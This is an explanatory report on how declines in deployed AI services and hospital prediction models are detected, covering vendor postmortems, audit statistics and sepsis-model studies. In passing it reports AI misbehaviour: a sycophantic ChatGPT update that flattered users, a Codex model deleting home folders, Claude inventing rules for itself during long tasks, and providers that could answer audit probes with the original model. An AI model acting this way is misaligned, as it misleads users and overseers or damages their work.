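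A customer who uses a model through a reseller could see a sudden fall in quality even though the developer has changed nothing. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three "shadow" services that claim to pass requests on to official models, often for customers in regions without access. The services failed 45.83% of the identity tests, and their performance differed from that of the official models by up to 47.21%.

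### A changed service is not necessarily a worse one

Together AI's customers may well have got better answers from the larger, newer model, but the alarm would have looked much the same if the company had switched to a smaller one.

Some changes have little to do with quality. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) compare the answers to 800 short requests every few hours. In December 2025 their monitor flagged a model hosted by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. In November, the monitor had raised an alarm for almost every check of the model Kimi K2 at another host, DeepInfra, but never at Moonshot, the model's developer. Such constant alarms may just mean that requests go to a varying mix of machines.

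One of Gao and colleagues' prompt sets consisted of programming tasks with automatic tests, so they could compare distance with quality. MMD explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of endpoints were far apart but about equally accurate, often because both were nearly always wrong but in different ways.

Similarity to a reference can track test scores more closely when all the changes are of one kind. *Token Arena* (2026) examined 19 endpoints that serve the open model gpt-oss-120B. Six of them, which their hosts labelled as faster or compressed versions, averaged 92.1 in similarity to the reference, compared with 99.7 for the other 13. The six also scored 5.5 points lower on one maths test and 9.0 points lower on another. The paper calls low similarity an early warning of damage from compression. This interpretation is reasonable if compression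 is the likely cause, but a switch to a better model would also lower the similarity.

### Faults that repeated probes miss

A fault may affect only a small share of requests, for example if one server in a hundred is faulty. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries an audit needs:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the share of requests affected, q is the chance that an affected answer shows a telltale sign, and δ is the accepted chance of missing the fault. With q = 50% and δ = 5%, a tester needs about 40 queries if 15% of requests are affected and about 600 if 1% are.

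The formula assumes that healthy answers never show the sign. If 5% of them do, a fault in 1% of requests raises the rate to only 5.45%, and detecting that increase reliably takes roughly 19,000 queries. Fang and colleagues found in simulations that their audit detected a substituted model 95% of the time when the substitute answered at least 15% of requests. A service could therefore give one customer in fifty much worse answers without failing such an audit.

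Other faults never appear in the interface that outsiders test. In 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) on three occasions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. Testers who queried the model directly would presumably have missed the changes, because the altered prompt was part of the X product.

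Very short probes also miss changes that appear only later in an answer or a session. A cut in reasoning effort, or a fault that damages only long transcripts, may leave the first token after "x" unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues give another example, a provider that shortens its answers at busy times, though they think most changes would affect the first token. A dishonest provider could also recognise the probes and answer them with the original model.

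### From a cheap alarm to a quality test

Sameness tests are most useful for deciding when to run a quality test, as Chauvin and colleagues propose. A customer could combine the two as follows:

1. Measure quality once, on the customer's own tasks, and keep every answer.
2. Run a sameness test every hour.
3. After an alarm, repeat the sameness test to rule out a brief disturbance.
4. If the change persists, run the full quality test again and compare the results from before and after.
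5. Use the new results as the baseline for the next alarm.

The first step has to happen before anyone suspects a decline, because customers of a closed model usually can't go back to a version the provider has replaced. If a model's weights are published, customers can run the original version at any time.

Suppose each run costs $0.50 and the customer wants to detect a fall from 58% to 54%, which takes about 2,400 runs before the change and 2,400 after it. At 50 runs a day, the second batch would take 48 days, and daily testing would cost about $9,100 a year. A customer who waits for an alarm can finish the second batch within a day for $1,200. The alarm also shows when the change happened, so the customer knows which results belong to each version.

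Asking the same questions before and after makes the comparison more precise. Only answers that switch between right and wrong contribute to the difference, and its margin is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(number of switched answers) / number of questions

In the compression experiment described earlier, 3,194 of about 25,000 answers switched, which gives a margin of ±0.44 points. About 675 switched after a change of chip, which gives a margin of ±0.20 points. This is how *When LLMs get significantly worse* can detect falls of only 0.3 points, although a customer with 500 questions would have a much wider margin.

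The quality test should use the customer's own tasks because an update can help one customer and harm another. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, studied three upgrades between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol by asking each model 900 questions 50 times. For every upgrade and every type of question, the newer model did reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. Where the average score rose, by up to 7.3 points, the newer model did worse on as many as 8.3% of the questions.

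As with drift alarms, the customer also needs to test quality occasionally even without an alarm, in case the right answers have changed while the service has stayed the same.

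## Quality drops that AI companies confirmed

Outside tests can show that a service has changed, but usually only the company that runs it knows what changed and when. After waves of complaints, Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of this information. Their reports give dates for known faults, so we can check which signals changed at those times and which tests failed to detect the faults. Outsiders have to trust the companies for most of the details.

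### Three overlapping faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual level of complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persisted.

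The oldest fault, which began on 5 August, mistakenly sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to one of these servers. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, which reached the last platform, Amazon Bedrock, on 18 September.

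On 25 August, a configuration error on one type of chip began to corrupt the model's output. The model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the configuration change on 2 September.

The remaining fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. Before Claude writes a token, the serving software finds the most probable candidates. Anthropic used a fast approximate search for this. It was supposed to make mistakes only among improbable tokens, but for some models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) it returned completely wrong results. A workaround for another bug had hidden the fault since December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause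 of that other bug. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, and the result could change when engineers switched on debugging tools. A test that ran outside production with different batch sizes might have passed every time.

### How a small fault disappears in an average

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, has engineers check some answers by hand and tries the change on a small group of users. These checks did not catch the faults. The routing fault was missed mostly because it affected so few answers. Even if all of the 0.8% of answers that were misrouted were wrong, the average score would fall by at most 0.8 points, and by only 0.46 points for a system that normally solves 58% of its tasks. Detecting a 0.46-point fall takes about 89,000 runs by the formula used earlier, or almost five years at 50 runs a day. Some misrouted answers were presumably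 still correct, which would make the fall smaller and detection even slower.

In the worst hour, the fall could have been as large as 9.3 points. About 220 runs would have been enough to detect a fall that large, but only if they all took place within that hour.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly the fault affected users. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first one, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic writes that this led to contradictory reports. Scoring live answers separately for each group of servers would have kept the overall average from diluting the fault, because the misrouted requests all went to one group.

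Some faults have symptoms so unusual that operators can find them without measuring an average. A model that is working correctly almost never puts Thai characters in an answer to an English question. If one answer in 1,000 contained them, a program that scanned 3,000 live answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

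Another reason the tests missed the faults, according to Anthropic, is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Coding tests usually score only the final result, so a model that makes a syntax error and then fixes it still passes, even though a user would have seen the error and waited for the fix.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic traced another wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. These changes did not affect the API, through which customers' own programs reach the model, so outsiders who tested only the API would have found nothing wrong.

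On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had already shown that medium effort gave slightly lower quality and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic considered this trade-off acceptable, but users disagreed. It announced the change inside the program and made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

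On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to save computation when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Some also complained that they reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic thinks the bug caused this too, because the deletions forced its servers to reprocess text that would otherwise have been cached.

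This bug got through human and AI reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. A daily test such as Marginlab's would probably also have missed it, because a benchmark task rarely sits idle for an hour. To catch it, a tester would have to pause a session for more than an hour, continue for several turns and compare the results with an uninterrupted session's. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

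On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no drop in quality. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and on one test scores were 3% lower with the instruction. With so many lines and tests, a single drop of that size could be chance, but it appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes a real effect more likely. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. It made sense not to wait for stronger evidence, because little would be lost by removing the instruction even if it was harmless.

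Users were unhappy with how long Anthropic took to explain itself. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had pointed to its list of updates, which mentioned the effort change. Ten days later, Fortune reported that some users had told the company they felt "gaslit". A technology executive quoted by LeadDev noted that about seven weeks had passed between the first change and the full explanation. The explanation does not mention another complaint, reported by InfoQ (2026), that Claude Code hands some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model.

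### What one team's logs could show

The most detailed outside evidence from this period is in the programmer Ben Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude wrote the analysis from logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions on four projects between 30 January and 1 April. TechRadar reports that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, published the findings on GitHub and said that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

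In early March, Claude Code gradually stopped showing the model's thinking, so the analysis estimated its length from signatures. A signature is a string of characters that comes with each block of thinking and remains in the log when the text is hidden. In 7,146 blocks with both text and a signature, the lengths of the two had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in the first ten days to 720 in late February, a fall of 67%.

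The analysis also counted how many files Claude read for each file it edited, because a careful programmer looks at related code before changing anything. The ratio fell from 6.6 before 13 February to 2.0 after 8 March. The table compares the weekly figures with the changes for which Anthropic has given dates.

| Week starting | Reads per edit | Change in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
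| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Model decides how long to think |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort; hiding of thinking begins |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Thinking fully hidden |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug that erased reasoning |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

The changes in the ratio did not closely match the timing of the confirmed faults. Most of the fall came before the first fault began on 4 March, and the ratio hardly changed after the bug of 26 March. It also fell by 71% in the first two weeks, which the analysis counts as part of the good period. The kind of work the team was doing may therefore affect the ratio as much as the model's quality does.

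The team's work did change. Vanik ran one to three sessions at once in February and five to ten or more in early March, spread over ten projects. Based on the figures in the analysis, the good period contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the 16 days from 8 March. Vanik says that Claude deleted the January logs. Much of the February data is probably missing too, because the records contain 5,608 prompts but only 1,498 requests to the model, and every prompt should cause at least one request.

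The weakest figure comes from a script that searched Claude's messages for phrases such as "should I continue?" and "known limitation", and made the model keep working when it found one. The script found 173 messages in 17 days after 8 March and none before. But Vanik wrote it after the problems began and added each phrase in response to an incident, so the list was bound to fit the later period better. Some of the phrases can also be accurate, for example when a fault existed before Claude changed the code.

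The user's interruptions of the model are a better sign of trouble. They rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 actions, a rate that would not rise just because there was more work. But the new projects may have been harder, and a user who already suspects a decline is likely to watch more closely.

#### The reply from Anthropic

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied that hiding the thinking changed only the display. He attributed the fall in thinking to two changes to default settings. Adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think, became the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, and medium effort became the default effort level on 3 March (Anthropic's later report says 4 March).

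The logs support Cherny's claim about the display. The estimated median length of the thinking was about 560 characters in the first five days of March, when nearly all of it was still visible, and about 600 after all of it was hidden. By his dates, the ten-day baseline for the 67% figure ended just before the switch to Opus 4.6, so the figure may come from comparing two different models.

The reply did not settle whether quality had fallen. Another user sent five sessions that had gone wrong to Cherny, who confirmed that they had run at high effort, so the new default had not caused the failures. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up details such as a version number, but its answers were correct on turns with deep reasoning. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One user found that this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the sessions still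 got poor results. Anthropic's report on the three changes does not mention adaptive thinking as a cause.

Signature length was a good enough proxy to show, several weeks before Anthropic confirmed any problem, that the model was thinking less. But relying on it led the analysis to the wrong cause. It also can't be used to measure how much worse the code became, because nobody gave the model the same tasks before and after the decline. The logs end before the fixes of 7 and 10 April, so they don't show whether reads per edit recovered. A recovery within days of those fixes would have made the case for using that ratio as a quality signal much stronger.

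### An update that users liked too much

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

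The update had passed OpenAI's offline tests, which were not designed to measure sycophancy. It had also done well in an A/B test, where a small share of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it.

Approval clicks are a poor measure of quality when an update changes how readily people approve answers. Suppose 80% of answers are good, and users approve 80% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones, for an overall approval rate of 74%. An update then reduces the share of good answers to 70% but makes the bad ones more flattering, so users approve 70% of those. The approval rate rises to 77% even though quality has fallen.

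OpenAI had also trained the update on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers are better, so a company needs to judge such an update by a measure that wasn't used in training.

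OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the user trial over the concerns of expert testers. That is fair in hindsight, and OpenAI says it will now block a release over such concerns even when the test results are good. But OpenAI has not published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so this one case doesn't show how much weight to give their doubts in future.

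### Complaints about Codex without a single large cause

Later in 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, had got worse. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that neither the company's main product statistics nor its staff's use of Codex showed a problem. A dedicated team investigated for a week and found no single large cause.

OpenAI's team found several small problems. Some older machines performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed them. A bug in how the software chose tokens could make the model switch languages mid-answer, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary, had also become more common, and OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance falls with each compaction in a session.

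To find the faulty machines, the team checked whether the number of users who kept using Codex each hour varied with the hardware, software version and time of day. People stop work for many reasons, so retention is a crude proxy for quality. The team also tested each type of hardware directly, and both methods pointed to the same machines.

Users complained that tasks took much longer, but Tibo found that response times had improved overall. In some sessions, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, which would make a task slow even if every response was fast.

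The investigation missed at least one serious fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, the developer who found the fault, explains that a security feature released on 1 October removed certain settings from programs that Codex started. On some computers, those programs could then no longer find fast mathematical software or use the graphics chip. One calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. The programs still gave correct results without an error message, so users noticed only that Codex felt slow.

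OpenAI had tested every version of Codex from 0.40 onwards, including the one that introduced this fault, but the test machines presumably did not depend on the missing settings. The developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty release. This account comes from the developer who solved the problem, but OpenAI's release notes credit the investigation.

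In July 2026, a handful of user reports also led OpenAI to a rare but severe fault. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux confirmed that GPT-5.6 sometimes deleted a user's home folder by mistake, mostly when the user had given Codex full access to the computer and turned off its protections (quoted in Willison, 2026). A handful of failures doesn't visibly change an average score, however much damage each one does.

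### Weaker answers by design

Companies also lower quality on purpose for requests they consider dangerous. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on its use for AI research. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company reversed the policy after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that it never intentionally degrades its models.

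In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because a visible one takes longer to build, since users can probe it for weaknesses, and because a hidden one can be narrower and affect fewer harmless requests. Anthropic called hiding it "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now visibly go to the weaker Opus 4.8. A tester could have discovered the hidden limits only by asking questions about AI research, since a general test would contain too few of them.

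Visible rerouting still complicates measurement. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis found Fable 5 passed about 8% of its test tasks to Opus 4.8, and that Artificial Analysis included those answers in the score. If Opus 4.8 did ten points worse on these tasks, the blended score would be 0.8 points lower than Fable 5's own score. A stricter safety filter could therefore look like a decline in the model. OpenAI also sends suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, according to its *Cyber Safety*. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes OpenAI's plan to notify affected users. Testers should record which model answered each question and report the rerouted answers separately.

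Hidden limits also make later suspicions harder to dismiss. In November 2026, several users claimed that Claude was sabotaging their work, especially on AI research. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports that Anthropic denied this. Spokesman Edwin Arbus said that Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself during a long task and follows them too rigidly. He also confirmed that Fable 5.2 has limits on some research that could greatly speed up AI development.

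Some of these users had asked Claude to explain itself and published its confessions. Drew Breunig, the founder of a software company, objected that a model nearly always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was right. His objection also applies to Vanik's logs, where Claude's admitted errors rose from 0.1 to 0.5 per 1,000 actions. Claude admitted those errors after the user had corrected it, so the rate mostly measures how often the user complained.

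### Complaints as an alarm

User complaints were the first sign of trouble in most of these cases. Complaints can reveal faults that an average hides. Suppose a service answers a million requests a day, and users complain about one normal answer in 2,000 and one broken answer in 50. On a normal day there are 500 complaints. A fault that breaks 0.8% of answers raises the number to about 656, an increase of 31%, while accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. If the fault spreads to 16% of answers, complaints rise to about 3,600.

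A 31% rise in complaints is still easy to miss, because a popular post or a price increase can cause the same rise. Complaints at Anthropic, for example, looked like normal variation in early August 2025 but not at the end of the month. Complaints also increase with the number of users, so a company should track complaints per request.

These cases make complaints look more reliable than they are. Companies often investigate because users complain, so a fault that nobody noticed is unlikely to appear in a published report. The reports also don't show how often complaints rose when nothing was wrong. The closest example is the Codex investigation, where the complaints were far out of proportion to any fault the team could find at the time.

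Complaints are more useful when the company knows which part of the system produced the answer. OpenAI changed the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran it. This helps distinguish hardware faults from bad publicity, because a faulty machine raises complaints only among the users it serves, while an angry post online should raise them across all machines. Anthropic's privacy rules made this kind of tracing harder in 2025 by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic has since promised better tools for investigating reports and continuous quality tests on the live service.

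The table counts the days from the start of each fault to its fix.

| Fault | First signal | Checks that missed it | Days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests, 2025 | User reports | Benchmarks, spot checks | 30, or 44 on the last platform |
| Claude: corrupted output, 2025 | User reports | Benchmarks, spot checks | 8 |
| Claude: compiler fault, 2025 | User reports | Benchmarks, spot checks | About 10 for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
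| Claude Code: lower default effort, 2026 | Internal tests, which showed a small loss | None | 34 |
| Claude Code: erased reasoning, 2026 | User reports | Code review, automated tests, staff use | 15 |
| Claude Code: length limit, 2026 | Broader tests, during an investigation of complaints | Several weeks of earlier tests | 4 |
| ChatGPT: sycophantic update, 2025 | Expert testers, before release | Offline tests, user trial | About 5 |
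| Codex: language switching, 2025 | User reports | Main product statistics | Start date not published |
| Codex: missing settings, 2025–26 | User reports of slowness | Tests of each version, October investigation | 100 |

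## Prediction models in hospitals

Hospitals usually find out within days or weeks what happened to a patient, whereas AI companies rarely learn whether a chatbot's answer was useful. Hospitals should therefore be able to test their models directly, but this is difficult in practice because doctors disagree about which patients had the predicted condition, and because a useful warning changes the outcome that the hospital later compares it with.

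### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays in their own hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They measured an AUROC of 63%, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors had often acted already, and of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received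 antibiotics in time.

The gap of 13 to 20 points between Epic's figure and the Michigan team's mostly reflects different definitions of a correct answer rather than degradation. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The model may have performed no better when Epic tested it than when the Michigan team did. A hospital that took Epic's figure as its baseline and then measured the model the Michigan team's way would have found a steep apparent decline in the first month.

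Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in independent tests of the model. An AUROC from another hospital is therefore also a poor baseline.

### More alerts when COVID-19 arrived

Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many sepsis alerts in spring 2020, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the number of alerts had risen at Michigan and in three other health systems. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a typical day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three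 weeks after it.

Part of this rise came from the smaller number of patients, since hospitals had cancelled planned operations and many of the healthier patients were gone. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have come to 14% of the smaller total. The rest of the rise, from 14% to 21%, comes from 410 additional alerts a day.

Those 410 alerts may have been right, because the remaining patients were sicker, or wrong, because COVID-19 can resemble the bacterial infections the model had learned from. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and a rise in alerts, like the drift alarm for the Canadian chest X-rays, doesn't show whether accuracy fell. The episode has nevertheless become a standard example of a model that got worse, as in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025).

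The number of alerts measures workload directly. If nurses can't respond to 43% more alerts, a hospital may be right to pause the alerts even if all of them are correct. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals designed their sepsis procedures mainly for bacterial infections, so a correct alert could still have led to an unsuitable response.

### The second version of the model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one formula, learns from each hospital's records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the old version.

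*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one calculated scores in the background, so the comparison used the same patients and labels for both. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

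The study also shows that a change in the evaluation method could easily be mistaken for a change in the model. At Michigan, the new version's AUROC was 0.82 when each hospital visit counted once. When the researchers compared every score with what happened in the next four hours, the AUROC was 0.75, and the share of correct alerts fell from 13% to 2%. The score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so using Michigan's threshold at Emory would have produced far more alerts, and using Emory's at Michigan far fewer.

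Measured performance also depends on which patients are excluded. The new version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before they had a reliable score. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%. If a hospital's laboratory became slower, the model would miss more cases, but a report with these exclusions might show no change.

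### Probabilities can go wrong while rankings hold

The comparison of the two versions covers only the period just after launch, and there is little evidence on what happens later. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* (2023), a review, found that 66% of post-launch studies did not report the model's accuracy in use. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported a marked decline.

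The most consistent finding is that models lose calibration. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, call this one of the most common kinds of deterioration in practice and cite a 2017 study by Davis and colleagues among the evidence. *Validation is not enough* (2026) found that calibration worsened earlier and more than ranking in several deployed clinical AI systems. AUROC, which measures ranking, often remained acceptable for long periods while the predicted probabilities drifted away from the true rates.

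The Lending Club models showed the same pattern, which in a hospital can send care to the wrong patients. Suppose a ward gives extra care to anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, and better routine care then halves everybody's risk. If the model still predicts the old risks, the ward can end up giving extra care to patients whose actual risk is now below 10%.

| Patients | Predicted risk | Risk at launch | Risk now |
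|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 300 | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| 500 | 2% | 2% | 1% |

The order of the groups has not changed, and AUROC has only fallen from 0.78 to 0.77. But the ward still gives extra care to the 300 patients in the middle group, whose risk is now well below the threshold and who make up 60% of those receiving that care. Halving the predicted risks would fix this, but someone would first have to compare predictions with outcomes to find the error.

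*Validation is not enough* also reports that missing inputs, late data and changes in which inputs were available were associated with the loss of calibration and often came before it, so they may give early warning. Changes in patient demographics were a weaker sign. These associations don't prove that faulty data caused the decline. Still, a hospital can count missing values every day without labels, and they are worth fixing even if they haven't yet harmed the predictions.

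Retraining can sometimes prevent the loss. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues used surgical records to apply a monitor to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. The monitor raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when they left the model unchanged, but the model stayed well calibrated when they kept retraining it.

A model can also lose calibration after launch because its warnings lead to effective treatment. High-risk patients then do better than the model predicted, so it seems to overestimate their risk.

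### Treatment that changes the outcome

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless someone intervenes. A model flags 80 of them and 80 patients who would have been fine. Half of its alerts are right (its precision), and it catches 80% of the patients at risk (its sensitivity). Doctors then treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 80 patients who needed it.

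| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorated | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, did not deteriorate | 80 | 120 |
| Not flagged, deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, did not deteriorate | 820 | 820 |
| Precision | 50% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model's predictions are the same in both columns, but the 40 patients whom the alerts helped to save appear in the records as false alarms. A better treatment would make the model look even worse. If doctors saved 90% of the 80 patients, recorded precision would be 5% and sensitivity 29%.

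Recorded precision can also rise when care gets worse. If staff grew tired of the alerts and stopped responding, the alerts would no longer save anyone. Recorded precision would then climb back to 50%, and a monitor that tracked only precision would show a recovery.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used a published hospital model to test how treatment affects measured performance. They took patients whom the model had flagged but doctors had not treated, and simulated treatment for some of them. AUROC fell sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model's predictions had not changed. The researchers warn that a hospital could respond by updating or abandoning a model that works.

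Updating a model can harm patients. A model retrained on the records above would predict that only 25% of patients like the flagged ones deteriorate. It might then stop flagging some of them, and they would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) calls such loops an under-recognised threat to prediction models in intensive care.

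Sepsis alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The clinical definition counts an infection as suspected only if doctors order both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt them to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, and the records then show a correct prediction. If this happened to 20 of the 80 false alarms in the example, recorded precision would be 37.5%, because the two errors would partly cancel out.

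Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results for the new sepsis model, but they note that the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch and that all four health systems already had sepsis alerts from the old version. Both facts are reassuring but not conclusive, because the rate would also have stayed the same if the alerts had prevented about as many recorded cases as they created.

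### Recovering the true accuracy

Hospitals can measure a model's performance most cleanly before launch, by running it silently for a few months. Because nobody acts on its scores, the outcomes are those that would have occurred without it. This gives a sound baseline but can't show whether the model declines after launch. The hospitals in the sepsis study could not run both versions silently because they relied on the alerts for patient care.

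#### Withholding some alerts

After deploying a prediction model, a hospital can withhold a random share of the model's alerts and track what happens to the patients whose alerts were withheld. This amounts to a permanent clinical trial, and it requires no assumptions about how doctors choose whom to treat.

Withholding alerts to measure a model's precision harms patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in precision from 50% to 40%, a hospital would have to withhold about 190 alerts, even if it knew the original precision exactly. At 40% precision, 76 of those patients would deteriorate, and treatment would have saved about 38 of them. For this reason, Ansari and colleagues object to withholding alerts once doctors rely on a model.

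The objection to withholding alerts is weaker for a model that helps little. In the first Michigan test, fewer than 3% of the flagged stays involved sepsis that doctors had not treated in time. Withholding 190 of those alerts would have affected about five such patients, and an alert might not have helped them. Random withholding is therefore easiest to justify in the first months, before anyone knows whether the alerts help.

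#### Watching the patients who were not treated

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues propose monitoring only patients who received the usual care, because no intervention altered their outcomes. Doctors mostly leave low-risk patients untreated, so this group is not typical and its overall deterioration rate is of little use. The method instead compares patients with the same predicted risk. If 30% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% used to deteriorate and now 45% do, something has changed.

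This works if doctors' treatment choices among patients with the same score are unrelated to who would deteriorate. It also works if doctors tend to treat the sicker patients, as long as that tendency stays constant over time. A new blood test could break both conditions by helping doctors spot who needs treatment. The patients left untreated would then be healthier on average, and the monitor might indicate that the model had changed.

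The method also needs untreated patients at every level of risk. In the table, doctors treat all 160 flagged patients, so there are no untreated patients to check the alerts against. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues found in simulations that too much trust in a model can delay detection of a decline in its performance.

#### Weighting and randomised treatment

Another option is to give more weight to untreated patients who were likely to be treated. An untreated patient who had a 20% chance of going without treatment counts five times, to represent similar patients whom doctors treated. The hospital can estimate these chances from its records or set them by randomising treatment.

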